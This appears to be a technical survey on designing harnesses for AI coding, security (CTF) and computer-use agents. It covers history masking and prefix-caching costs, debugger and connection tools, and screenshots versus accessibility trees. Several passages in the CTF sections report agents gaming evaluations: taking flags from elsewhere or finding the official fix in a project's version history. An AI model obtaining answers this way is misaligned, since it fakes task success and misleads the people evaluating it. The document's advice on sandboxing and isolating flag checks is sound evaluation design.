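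Combining masking with summarising cost the least. The combined method masked from the start and summarised only after 43 turns had built up. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, it cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. It became less cost-efficient when the researchers went back to summarising 21 turns at a time.

### How prefix caching changes the price

For each token in a prompt, a model computes internal values that depend on all the tokens before it. With prefix caching, the server keeps these values. If the next prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the values up to the first difference, and the provider charges less for that part.

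An unedited history is ideal for prefix caching, because each prompt is the previous one with a new turn at the end. If the harness masks an old observation, the server has to reprocess everything after it, even though that text has not changed.

Kumar writes the cost of a run as

cost = Σ [p_cache × h + p_in × (C − h) + p_out × o]

The sum runs over all calls to the model. In each call, C is the number of tokens in the prompt, h is how many of them come from the cache, and o is the number of tokens the model writes. The three prices are for cached input, new input and output. If the harness only adds to the history, C − h is the number of tokens in the latest observation, assuming the server also caches the model's own output.

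In a simulation, Kumar applied this formula to 600 published trajectories and found that 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache. Charging the full price for all input would overstate the cost by a factor of about seven. If the cache worked only half as well, the factor would drop to 1.45.

### A worked example

An example run has 80 turns and a first prompt of 5,000 tokens. Each turn adds 250 tokens of reasoning and action and a 300-token observation, slightly above the medians in Kumar's trajectories. Cached text costs a tenth of the full price. Some servers do not reuse the model's own output, so in this example all 550 tokens from a turn count as new input in the next call.

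With an unedited history, the last prompt is 48,450 tokens long and the 80 prompts add up to 2,138,000 tokens. Each of the 48,450 tokens costs the full price once and a tenth after that. Measured in full-price tokens, the input costs

48,450 + 0.1 × 2,089,550 ≈ 257,000

Now suppose the harness keeps the latest ten observations and masks one more each turn, starting with the 12th call. Each prompt then matches the previous one only up to the newly masked observation. The ten turns after it contain 5,500 tokens, which all cost the full price although only 550 are new. If the placeholders are short enough to ignore, the total falls to 1,413,500 tokens, but 390,000 of them cost the full price:

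390,000 + 0.1 × 1,023,500 ≈ 492,000

The run processes 34% fewer input tokens, but its total input cost is 91% higher. With these numbers, masking one observation at a time saves money only if cached text costs more than about a third of the full price.

Masking in batches avoids most of the waste. For example, the harness can wait until it has 30 unmasked observations, then mask the oldest 20 together and leave the history unchanged for the next 20 turns.

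| Observations masked at a time | Input tokens | Cost in full-price tokens | Change in cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2,138,000 | 257,000 | – |
| 1 | 1,414,000 | 492,000 | +91% |
| 5 | 1,456,000 | 259,000 | +1% |
| 10 | 1,508,000 | 233,000 | −9% |
| 20 | 1,598,000 | 230,000 | −11% |

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when an edit pays for itself:

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

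B is the number of tokens removed, and S is the number of later tokens that lose their place in the cache. R is the number of calls still to come, and c is the cached price as a share of the full price. In the example, masking one observation removes 300 tokens and pushes 4,950 out of the cache, so it needs 149 more calls to break even, which is more than the whole run contains. Masking a batch of 20 removes 6,000 tokens and pushes 9,700 out of the cache, so it needs only 15. The third batch of 20 loses money because only ten calls are left. A harness that skipped it would reduce the cost to 227,000.

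Some current prices make editing the history even less attractive. Park and colleagues list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 at which reading from the cache costs 5% of the normal input price and writing to it costs 125%. At those prices, compared with leaving the history alone, masking one observation at a time would cost 3.3 times as much, and masking in batches of 20 would cost about 5% more.

### Costs in real runs

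The savings reported so far depend on how each study priced caching. Fan and colleagues used one price for all input, so their cost ranking may not hold where cached text is cheap. Lewis reports prompt tokens but no prices. Lindenbauer and colleagues calculated the Qwen costs from Alibaba's price list, which offered no discount on cached text for Qwen3-32B.

The Gemini costs are harder to dismiss because they are what Google actually charged, and masking still cut them by more than half. Google's cache may have matched fewer prompts than the formula assumes, which would have made sending the full history more expensive than the formula predicts.

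Yang and colleagues ran agents with and without masking and priced the same runs in two ways. One version masked observations one at a time, keeping the latest ten, as in *The Complexity Trap*. The batch version masked all observations older than the latest ten whenever their rule predicted a saving. The table shows the change in total cost, including output, compared with an unedited history.

| Model | One at a time, no cache discount | One at a time, cached at a tenth | Batches, cached at a tenth |
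|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | −19% | +116% | +2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −25% | +87% | +1.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | −36% | +38% | −13% |
| Gemma-4-26B | −19% | +56% | +14% |

The first two columns of results have opposite signs for every model. Masking in batches removed most of the extra cost but saved money only for GLM-4.7-Flash, which had long runs. The rule assumes that the agent will act as it would have with the full history. If the agent's actions had stayed the same, masking in batches would have saved Qwen3.6-27B between 3% and 22%. In real runs, the agent reacted to the missing text by taking more steps, which cancelled the saving.

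In the same study, with cached text priced at a tenth of the rate for uncached text, summaries raised costs by 22% for Qwen3.6-27B and 28% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. They cut costs by 19% for Qwen3.8-27B, but its solve rate fell by 7.8 points.

In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested how the coding agents mini-SWE-agent and Trae behave after losing part of their history. They deleted random parts of older turns, varying what they deleted and how much. Deleting tool output raised the share of file reads that were repeats to as much as 7.5 times its normal level. Deleting reasoning usually had no effect on success.

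When the harness left the two latest turns intact, the agents solved significantly fewer tasks in only 5 of 42 tests, compared with 19 when it deleted text before the agent had used it. With the two-turn delay, editing the history cost less than leaving it unedited in 26 of the 42 tests if all input had the same price, but in none if cached text was a tenth of the price. The harness edited each turn as soon as the turn was old enough, so these results are little evidence of how editing in large batches would perform.

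In Kumar's trajectories, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale) and the average size of an observation for 4%. This is partly because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns, but it shows why saving a few hundred tokens is a mistake if the agent then has to reread a file.

### Choosing when to edit the history

Newer systems decide what to remove separately from when to remove it. *CADOC* (2026) describes a harness that marks text as replaceable but delays the changes, then makes them all together once waiting longer would be worse than rebuilding the cache. The system in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) rewrites the history only after the cache has expired, for example while a user was away. The server then has to process the whole prompt again anyway, so the edit loses no cached work.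 Agents in an evaluation rarely pause for that long, so this method is less useful there.

Park and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate which lines the agent will use again and how many turns remain. Their harness removes text only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of rebuilding the cache and of any extra turns to recover lost information. On 100 coding tasks with GPT-6-Luna, the method cut costs by 12%. The training data included runs on the same benchmark tasks, so the saving on new tasks may be smaller.

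### Settings for an evaluation

The best default is to leave the history unchanged until it approaches the context window's limit. The 80-turn run above never exceeds 48,450 tokens, so masking would save at most about a tenth of the input cost and would put the score at risk, as compression did on ProgramBench.

If some runs will overflow, the staged method is a good basis, but the harness should wait to mask until it can remove a large batch, such as 6,000 tokens or more. Otherwise, once the reasoning and the recent turns alone fill 60% of the window, every new turn triggers masking, and the harness goes back to editing one observation at a time. It should summarise only when masking no longer frees enough room. A recall tool is optional as long as the agent can reread files and rerun commands.

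When models have context windows of different sizes, a threshold set as a percentage of the window lets the model with the larger window keep more of its history. That is reasonable if the evaluation treats the window as part of the model's ability. To compare the models with equal amounts of history, the evaluator should set the same token limit for every model.

The harness should save the exact prompts as well as the full history, and count attempts that overflowed the context window separately from attempts that produced a wrong answer. It should also record token counts for new input, cached input and output separately, so that others can recalculate the cost at different prices.

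Two versions of an agent should not run side by side on one server during a cost comparison, because each can reuse text the other has just cached. When Yang and colleagues tested adding retrieved code to the prompt, this sharing made the extra cost look like 8% instead of 36%.

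## Tools for security tasks

The interfaces described so far work best with programs that print their output and exit. Debuggers and network connections, which are common in security work, stay open and wait for more input. A basic shell tool handles them badly, so some security agents have extra commands for them.

Researchers often test security skills with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format from security competitions. The agent receives a deliberately vulnerable program or server, or an encrypted file, and has to recover a hidden string called a flag. *unix-ctf* (2026) describes flags of the form `flag{a3b1c9...}` and notes that they make scoring mechanical and unambiguous. Most of the experiments below use InterCode-CTF (100 challenges at high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (200 from a university competition) or Cybench (40 from professional competitions).

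A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) distinguishes flags obtained by solving the challenge from those the agent looked up elsewhere and those that appear only in its reasoning. The automatic check can also be wrong. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report faulty flag checks in four challenges from a collection of 658, including some that rejected correct flags.

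### Programs that wait for input

A basic shell tool runs a command, waits for it to exit and returns the output. Suppose the leap-year function is part of a compiled program called `calendar`, and the agent runs `gdb ./calendar` to inspect the function in a debugger. The debugger starts and waits for an instruction, but the harness is waiting for the debugger to exit, so nothing happens until a time limit ends the command.

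The agent can avoid this by giving all its instructions at once:

```
gdb -batch -ex 'break is_leap' -ex 'run' -ex 'print year' --args ./calendar 1900
```

This pauses the program when it reaches `is_leap`, prints the value of `year` and exits. It works as long as the agent knows every step in advance. If the value is unexpected, the agent has to start again with a longer list of commands. A Python script can exchange messages with a server, but the agent likewise has to decide beforehand how the script will respond to each reply.

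Some models don't adapt to this limit. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent using Gemini 1.5 Flash that started radare2, an interactive tool for analysing compiled programs, and then sent radare2's internal commands to the shell as if the tool were still open. GPT-4 Turbo made similar mistakes.

An interface can instead keep the debugger running beside the main shell. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, document commands for this, which the agent gives one per turn:

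```
debug_start ./calendar 1900
debug_add_breakpoint is_leap
debug_continue
debug_exec 'print year'
```

In their format, the observation after the last command would look like this:

```
$1 = 1900
(Open file: n/a)
(Current directory: /project)
(Interactive session: debug calendar)
bash-$
```

The agent can now read a file or run a script in the shell and then return to the paused program. The status line shows that the session is still open, so the model doesn't have to infer this from the history.

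To give an agent an interactive debugger, a designer can have the harness start `gdb` in the background and keep its input and output connected. The harness passes on each of the agent's commands and reads the output until the debugger's prompt reappears. Many servers have no fixed prompt, so a tool for connecting to them also needs a rule for when to stop reading, such as waiting two seconds and returning whatever has arrived. The connection should stay open when the time runs out.

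### A large tool set and a small one

Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo both reproduce the tools of EnIGMA, a 2024 security agent. EnIGMA has SWE-agent's commands for viewing, searching and editing files, an ordinary shell, and these additions:

| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Read a compiled program | `decompile`, `disassemble` |
| Run it step by step | `debug_start`, `debug_add_breakpoint`, `debug_continue`, `debug_step`, `debug_exec`, `debug_stop` |
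| Exchange messages with a server | `connect_start`, `connect_sendline`, `connect_exec`, `connect_stop` |
| Finish | `submit`, `exit_forfeit` |

A disassembler lists a program's machine instructions, while a decompiler reconstructs code closer to the original source. The commands for both tools return one function at a time, `main` by default, which keeps the output shorter. The output can still be extremely long, so Cyber-Zero prompts the agent to save it to a file and read it 100 lines at a time.

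The debugging commands cover the most common steps, and `debug_exec` passes any other instruction to `gdb`. This keeps the tool list short without removing features. One weakness is that `submit` is a shell command, so a quoting mistake can make a correct flag fail.

D-CIPHER's agents can run a shell command, create a file, disassemble or decompile a program, submit a flag or give up, but they have no interactive tools. Udeshi and colleagues included the disassembly and decompilation tools because Ghidra, the program behind them, has no direct command line. Agents use other security programs through the shell, and the prompt for each type of challenge suggests some of them. D-CIPHER divides the work among several agents. One explores the challenge and writes a prompt, a planner assigns tasks, and executors carry them out.

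### Comparing the two tool sets

Udeshi and colleagues compared D-CIPHER with EnIGMA and with the simpler agent they built D-CIPHER on. The table shows success rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackTheBox is a set of 50 challenges from a security training site.

| Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | HackTheBox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simpler agent | 13.0% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| EnIGMA | 13.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
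| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 22.5% | 44.0% |

EnIGMA solved one more challenge than the simpler agent on NYU CTF Bench, two more on Cybench and six fewer on HackTheBox. Its lead on NYU CTF Bench was larger with GPT-4o, at 9.5% against 6.0%. These figures are weak evidence about the tools because Udeshi and colleagues took EnIGMA's scores from its own paper but reran the simpler agent after the models had been updated. The two agents also differed in their prompts and in how they handled long output.

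D-CIPHER's lead may come more from its planner than from its smaller tool set. Without the planner, its score on NYU CTF Bench fell from 19.0% to 14.0%, close to the other two agents' scores.

Debugging and connection tools should help most with binary exploitation, where the agent has to make a compiled program misbehave. On these challenges in NYU CTF Bench, EnIGMA scored 18.0% and the simpler agent 7.7%, a difference of about four challenges. But a version of D-CIPHER with neither the prompt-writing agent nor interactive tools scored 28.2%. In reverse engineering, where the agent has to work out what a compiled program does, EnIGMA scored 17.7% and the simpler agent 21.6%.

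Other parts of the harness can shift scores as much as the tools seem to. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues built EnIGMA+, which keeps EnIGMA's commands but replaces its $3 budget per challenge with a limit of 40 turns and uses a simpler way to shorten long output. They also repaired some challenges and excluded those they couldn't set up. With these changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.7% on NYU CTF Bench and 25.0% on Cybench, compared with 13.5% and 20.0% in EnIGMA's own paper.

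A model's training can matter even more. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for software repair, solved 34.1% of InterCode-CTF through EnIGMA+, while the general model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 68.1%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that software repair skills don't transfer to security. Part of the problem may be the command format, since the 7B version, which scored 0%, failed to follow basic instructions. After training on simulated security trajectories in EnIGMA's format, the 32B and 7B versions scored 71.4% and 46.2%.

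### Strong results without interactive tools

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known evidence against the need for special tools. Their agent at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran shell commands and Python code but had no text editors or interactive programs. It solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF challenges (95%), while EnIGMA had solved 72 of 100. They concluded that strong performance on this benchmark does not require interactive tools.

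That conclusion holds, but the comparison doesn't show that interactive tools add nothing. Turtayev and colleagues also changed the models and prompts, gave the agent five attempts per challenge and excluded 15 challenges, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. EnIGMA must have solved between 57 and 72 of the remaining 85, so the gap on those 85 is between 9 and 24 challenges. Repeated attempts alone could account for much of it. In an earlier version of the Palisade agent, going from one attempt to ten raised GPT-4o's total from 26 to 43.

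The ablation is more informative about interface design. It started from the best version, in which GPT-4o chose the actions and a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote a plan.

| Change | Challenges solved, out of 85 |
|---|---:|
| None | 81 |
| Commands extracted from ordinary text | 73 |
| No extra security packages | 78 |
| Time limit of 10 seconds per command instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
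| No plan | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Of the interface changes, the form of the commands mattered most. The full version used structured output, which makes the model's reply fit a fixed schema. Without it, the agent solved eight fewer challenges, nearly as large a drop as from switching to a much smaller model. The differences of three or four challenges could be due to chance. None of the versions added an interactive debugger or a connection tool.

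Installing the right packages in advance is still a sensible precaution. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) examined earlier InterCode-CTF runs and found that many agents failed because a Python library was missing and they couldn't install it. Such failures make a model's security skills look worse than they are.

### Naptime

An often-cited result in favour of special tools comes from Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) built at Project Zero, Google's team for finding software vulnerabilities. Naptime gives a model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a tool for reporting a solution, which the system then checks automatically. They reported that scores on two parts of CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from Meta, rose from 0.05 to 1.00 and from 0.24 to 0.76.

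Those figures compare single attempts in Meta's paper with up to 20 attempts in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also report results with equal numbers of attempts. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, using a version of the memory corruption tests corrected to remove an unintended easy solution.

| Test | Original method, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original method, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
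|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The gains are still large on the first test, but they are relative to the original method, not a plain shell. In that method, the model received the source code and had to reply with a single JSON answer, without reasoning or running the program. Naptime added reasoning, feedback and up to 16 steps along with its tools, so the experiment shows the value of letting a model work as an agent but doesn't isolate the effect of the debugger.

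Two smaller changes also had large effects. In the original memory corruption tests, adding AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors more reliably, raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32 without any agent tools. On the buffer overflow tests, adding a sentence that stated the goal raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in Naptime from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts.

### A debugger instead of a shell

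*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) is a more controlled test of a debugger, in software repair. It compared two agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each agent three times. One agent had a shell, and the other had a live session of the Python debugger `pdb` and a restricted way to run scripts. Both had the same model, prompts, limits and tools for navigating, editing and testing code.

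| Model | Shell | Debugger | Two shell runs | One run of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 56.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |

The first two columns of results are average success rates for a single run. The last two show how often at least one of two runs succeeds, which tests whether the debugger solves problems that the shell can't. For one run of each agent, the estimate for a task is

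1 − (n − a)(n − b) / n²

where n is the number of runs per agent, and a and b are the numbers of successful runs with the shell and the debugger. If the shell agent solved a task once in three runs and the debugger agent solved it twice, the estimate is 1 − (2 × 1)/9, or 78%.

For both models, a second run with the shell helped more than a run with the debugger. Most of the debugger's apparent advantage on particular tasks, seen in a single pair of runs, disappeared with repeated runs. Adding the debugger to the shell didn't improve the success rate either.

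The debugger agent had the extra restriction that it couldn't edit code until it had successfully used the debugger. Magnuson and colleagues added this rule after pilot runs in which the agent kept editing without inspecting the program. They also note that the models may have had more training with shells than with debuggers.

The result may not carry over to security tasks. In a Python project, an agent can add a `print` statement to see a value, so a debugger adds little. The agent can't do that with a compiled program when it has no source code.

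### Choosing tools for a security evaluation

A shell with Python, common security packages and a decompiler is a reasonable starting point. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* found that, except in web challenges, the exploitation stage mostly consisted of writing and running a script. A shell is enough for that. The time limit per command should be minutes rather than seconds because some analysis programs are slow.

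Debugging and connection sessions are worth adding if, in pilot runs, commands hang while waiting for input or the agent keeps restarting scripts to get one step further. The designer should then run the same model with and without the session tools, using the same prompt, turn limit and number of attempts. The harness should log how often the agent uses each tool, because Zhuo and colleagues warn that models may not use the special commands regularly.

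The sandbox should allow connections only to the challenge's own server, so that agents can't look up published solutions online. With the packages already installed, most agents won't need anything else from the network. Files for checking the flag should also be kept outside the sandbox. As in Xue and colleagues' search experiment, the shell agent in an early run by Magnuson and colleagues found the official fix in the project's version history.

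## Showing a screen to an agent

Many programs have no useful command line, so an agent has to operate them through their windows and buttons. Each observation shows or describes the screen, and each action is an input such as a click or a keystroke. The agent has to turn an intended target, such as "the Save button", into the right element or coordinates. Researchers call this grounding, and its difficulty depends on how the interface represents the screen.

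### One dialog box in three forms

Suppose an agent has to delete one meeting from a calendar program. The meeting repeats every month, and the other dates should stay. The screen is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, with this dialog box in the middle:

```
+--------------------------------------------------+
| Delete event                                     |
|                                                  |
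| Delete "Team meeting" on 29 February?            |
| [ ] Delete all repeats                           |
|                                                  |
|                          [ Cancel ]  [ Delete ]  |
+--------------------------------------------------+
```

With a screenshot, the model receives only the image and has to estimate where the "Delete" button is. It writes the position in pixels from the top left corner of the screen, here as a call to PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard:

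```python
pyautogui.click(1138, 618)
```

The number of tokens depends on the model. If a model uses one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, the whole screen takes about 2,000 tokens.

An accessibility tree describes the same dialog in text. In the compact format that Xie and colleagues used for OSWorld, it would look roughly like this:

```
tag          name                text                     position      size
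dialog       Delete event                                 (710, 420)    (500, 240)
label                            Delete "Team meeting"…   (734, 450)    (452, 24)
check-box    Delete all repeats                           (734, 484)    (200, 24)
push-button  Cancel                                       (980, 600)    (96, 36)
push-button  Delete                                       (1090, 600)   (96, 36)
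```

The position is the element's top left corner, so the model adds half the width and half the height to find the centre, then writes the same click as before. These lines take roughly 150 tokens, but a real tree also lists everything else on the screen. Xie and colleagues found that about 90% of their filtered trees were no longer than 6,000 tokens.

The third form is a screenshot with set-of-mark labels, which are numbered boxes drawn around the elements:

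```
| [1] Delete all repeats                           |
|                                                  |
|                      [2] Cancel   [3] Delete     |
```

The model now only has to output an element's number, for example with `click(3)`, and the harness looks up the position. Xie and colleagues also gave the model a text list of the numbered elements without coordinates. This form uses 2,000 tokens for the image plus about ten per listed element.

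### Scaling and small targets

Model providers limit the size of images, so the harness often has to shrink a screenshot before sending it to the model. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of iPhone tasks, reduced screenshots from 1206 × 2622 pixels to 706 × 1536 to stay within Anthropic's limit of 1,568 pixels on the longer side.

If the harness shrinks the calendar screen to 1536 × 864, the centre of the "Delete" button moves to (910, 494). The harness then has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.25 before clicking. Otherwise, the click lands on the "Delete all repeats" checkbox.

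Models also give coordinates in different units. According to Jang and colleagues, Claude and OpenAI's models return pixels, while Gemini returns numbers from 0 to 999 whatever the image size. On that scale, the button is at about (592, 572). A conversion mistake looks just like poor aim by the model, so before an evaluation the designer should have each model click a few large targets in the corners and centre of a test page.

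Models also miss their targets when the coordinate conversion is correct. In 2024, Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. Current models still miss, though less often. Jang and colleagues counted how often a model tapped again within 60 pixels in the next step, which usually means that the first tap missed. With screenshots alone, this happened after 10.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's taps and 12.3% of GPT-5.4's.

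In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) count a wrong click as a grounding error only if the model intended the correct visible target and missed it. They had a model label the failures of GPT-5.4-mini and found a grounding error rate of 27.5% on OSWorld and 70.0% on WebForge, a web benchmark. They attribute the difference to the many small targets on web pages. On OSWorld, the agent more often failed because it did not find operations hidden in menus or behind keyboard shortcuts, a problem that sharper images would not fix.

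Developers now train models specifically to act from screenshots. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes one that receives no trees or labels and controls the mouse and keyboard directly. Its training included reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, so it learned from whether its actions led to the right result. The model scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7.

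### What accessibility trees leave out

Harnesses get accessibility trees from the operating system, as screen readers do. A tree can only include what the application's developer supplied. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens used to train agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, and the figure for input controls was 73%. If the buttons in the dialog above lacked descriptions, the tree would list two buttons without names.

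Programs that draw their own controls cause a similar problem. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for controlling computers through accessibility data, notes that a view such as a drawing canvas may appear in the accessibility tree as one large container with nothing useful inside. Other entries are out of date or list actions that do not work reliably.

Accessibility trees can also contain too much. Xie and colleagues found that the original trees in OSWorld were millions of tokens long, so they kept only five properties of each element that was visible, available and of a useful type. Jang and colleagues kept up to 200 visible, interactive elements per screen.

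A filter can remove something the agent needs. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows a detailed and a simple version of the tree for one web page. The detailed version marks the button "All Store Views" with `hasPopup: menu`, while the simple one gives only its type and name. An agent given the simple version has to click the button to learn that it opens a menu.

Even a complete accessibility tree does not make clear which elements are in front of others. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking page covered by a privacy dialog. An agent given the tree tried to use the form behind the dialog, because the tree listed both at the same level. An agent given a screenshot recognised the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong place until it ran out of steps.

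They solved this by rewriting the tree with fixed rules that list dialogs separately, merge duplicates, shorten long text, replace corners with centre points and group elements by region. With this version, the agent closed the dialog and completed the task.

Takeshita and colleagues then tested the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 OSWorld tasks, with two attempts at each. It solved 7.0% of tasks at least once with screenshots, 15.6% with an ordinary tree and 20.7% with the rewritten one. The rewritten tree used 22% as many tokens as the ordinary tree. Removing only the redundant text left the success rate at 15.6%. Some of the rules were specific to the applications in OSWorld, so the gain may be smaller with other software.

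Accessibility trees also take time to produce. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that the delay was much longer in applications with many elements, such as the LibreOffice programs.

### Labels and elements found in pixels

The set-of-mark method dates from 2023 and originally divided any image into regions and marked each one. Xie and colleagues instead drew the boxes from the accessibility tree. As a result, a button missing from the tree gets no number, and an element hidden behind a dialog may get a box drawn over the dialog.

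Another approach is to find the elements in the image. The agent in *Agent S* (2024) used text recognition to add elements to the tree. The same paper describes an agent for Windows that made its labels from the tree, text recognition and other image models. Text recognition cannot find a button that has only an icon, and *Tactile* reports that it also fails on low-contrast text, unusual fonts and overlapping windows. A detector may also draw one box around two buttons, so an agent that chooses the right number can still click in the wrong place.

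Labels work badly on crowded screens. Xie and colleagues suggest that the hundreds of boxes on a spreadsheet, one for each cell, hide the content and distract the model. An agent also cannot use a label's number to specify a position inside an element, such as a point on a photograph or where to drag a slider.

### Do trees and labels still help?

The table shows success rates from three comparisons. Each row uses one model and one set of tasks.

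| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **OSWorld, 2024** | | | |
| GPT-4V | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| ***ProjGuard*, 2026** | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| ***iOSWorld*, 2026** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% | – |
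| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 39.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 28.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 12.8% | 10.5% | – |

In 2024, adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o. The tree worked about as well without the screenshot, with GPT-4 solving 12.2% of tasks from the tree alone. Labels raised the scores of three of the four models and slightly lowered GPT-4o's.

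The newer results give little reason to use labels. In *ProjGuard* (2026), a safety-monitoring paper that made this comparison as a side experiment, both models did slightly worse with labels than with plain screenshots, and the tree helped only Claude. These differences are small and could partly be due to chance.

The gains in *iOSWorld* are much larger, which may be partly because the tree condition also offered extra actions, such as opening an app by name. Jang and colleagues write that about 70% of the tasks Opus 4.6 newly solved in this condition had earlier involved trouble with the home screen or switching apps. However, their breakdown of actions lists no use of the app-opening command by the Claude and GPT models, so the gains for these models seem to come mainly from the tree itself.

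But the apps were unusually well suited to trees. Jang and colleagues built them for the benchmark and required identifiers for accessibility software, whereas many real apps lack even basic descriptions. Their trees could also include off-screen text, which saved the agent from scrolling. Each attempt was limited to 50 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.3 steps with screenshots and 34.1 with the tree. In one task, it used all 50 steps without the tree, mostly on a payment control, but finished in 22 with it.

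The two smallest models did worse with the tree, which added about 3,100 tokens per step. GPT-5.4 Mini failed 22 of the 35 tasks it had solved with screenshots alone. Qwen3.5-35B often got stuck repeating itself. While setting an alarm, it made the same swipe 38 times in a row.

Adding a screenshot to a tree doesn't always help either. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on calendar tasks. The model succeeded in 13 of 104 attempts with the tree alone and in 9 of 105 with both. With so few successes, this comparison could only have detected a large effect.

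An accessibility tree can still help a strong model when the application describes its controls well, but Qwen-CUA's result on OSWorld-Verified shows that a high score no longer requires one.

### How many past screenshots to keep

A single screenshot may not show what has already happened. If the calendar shows no meeting on 29 February, the agent might have deleted it or be looking at the wrong month. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of computer and phone tasks, describes an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice.

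Studies disagree on the best number of past screenshots:

- Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that a longer history helped GPT-4V with set-of-mark labels and their text list, but not with screenshots alone.
- *Mano Technical Report* (2025) tested zero to four past images on OSWorld-Verified, and two worked best.
- *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) found that the score of its 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily with more images. It suggests that comparing successive screens helps the model notice and correct its mistakes.
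- *ReVision* (2026) removed the parts of each image that repeated earlier ones. Two small Qwen models then did better with five images than with three.

The differences probably reflect how each model was trained. A model trained on sequences of three images may not handle ten well, so the developer's setting is the best starting point. *CUA-Lite* (2026), for example, trains Qwen3.5-4B with one screenshot and the full text history.

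Qwen-CUA keeps up to 20 screenshots, which would take about 40,000 tokens at 2,000 each. When the 21st arrives, the harness masks the oldest ten together, then masks nothing more until there are 21 unmasked screenshots again. As with text, masking in batches preserves prefix caching. Qwen-CUA also used this method during training, so the model was trained to work from histories with masked screenshots.

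More screenshots can also make clicks less accurate. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier runs of similar tasks, it misread the state of the screen slightly less often, but its rate of grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. Cropping each old screenshot to the area around the action raised the success rate by 6.8 points over full screenshots. These results may not apply to screenshots from an agent's own recent history in the current run.

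### When to take the next screenshot

After the agent clicks "Delete", the dialog may take a second to close. If the harness captures the screen too soon, the screenshot still shows the dialog and the click appears to have failed. The agent may then click the same place again, where there could now be a different button.

The simplest solution is a fixed delay, but a delay long enough for a menu to open is too short for a program to start. Shen and colleagues' harness instead waits for the interface to settle after each action. One way to do this is to capture the screen several times a second until two successive images match, apart from tiny changes such as a blinking cursor. The harness should stop waiting after a few seconds in case a video is playing.

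The model should also be able to ask for more time. OSWorld has a `WAIT` action for this. The instructions for Anthropic's first computer-use tool in 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison reprinted, told the model to take another screenshot if a program had not opened yet.

Waiting affects the score when turns or time are limited. If every `WAIT` counts as a step, an agent on a slow virtual machine has fewer steps left for the task. In *iOSWorld*, 51% of the five commercial models' failures in the tree condition were attempts that used all 50 steps. Delays also take time. Two extra seconds per step add ten minutes to a run of 300 steps, which is the limit for most tasks in *OS-Omni*.

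If the agent receives both a screenshot and a tree, the harness should capture them together, after the screen has settled. The two can still disagree, so Jang and colleagues told their models to trust the screenshot over the tree.

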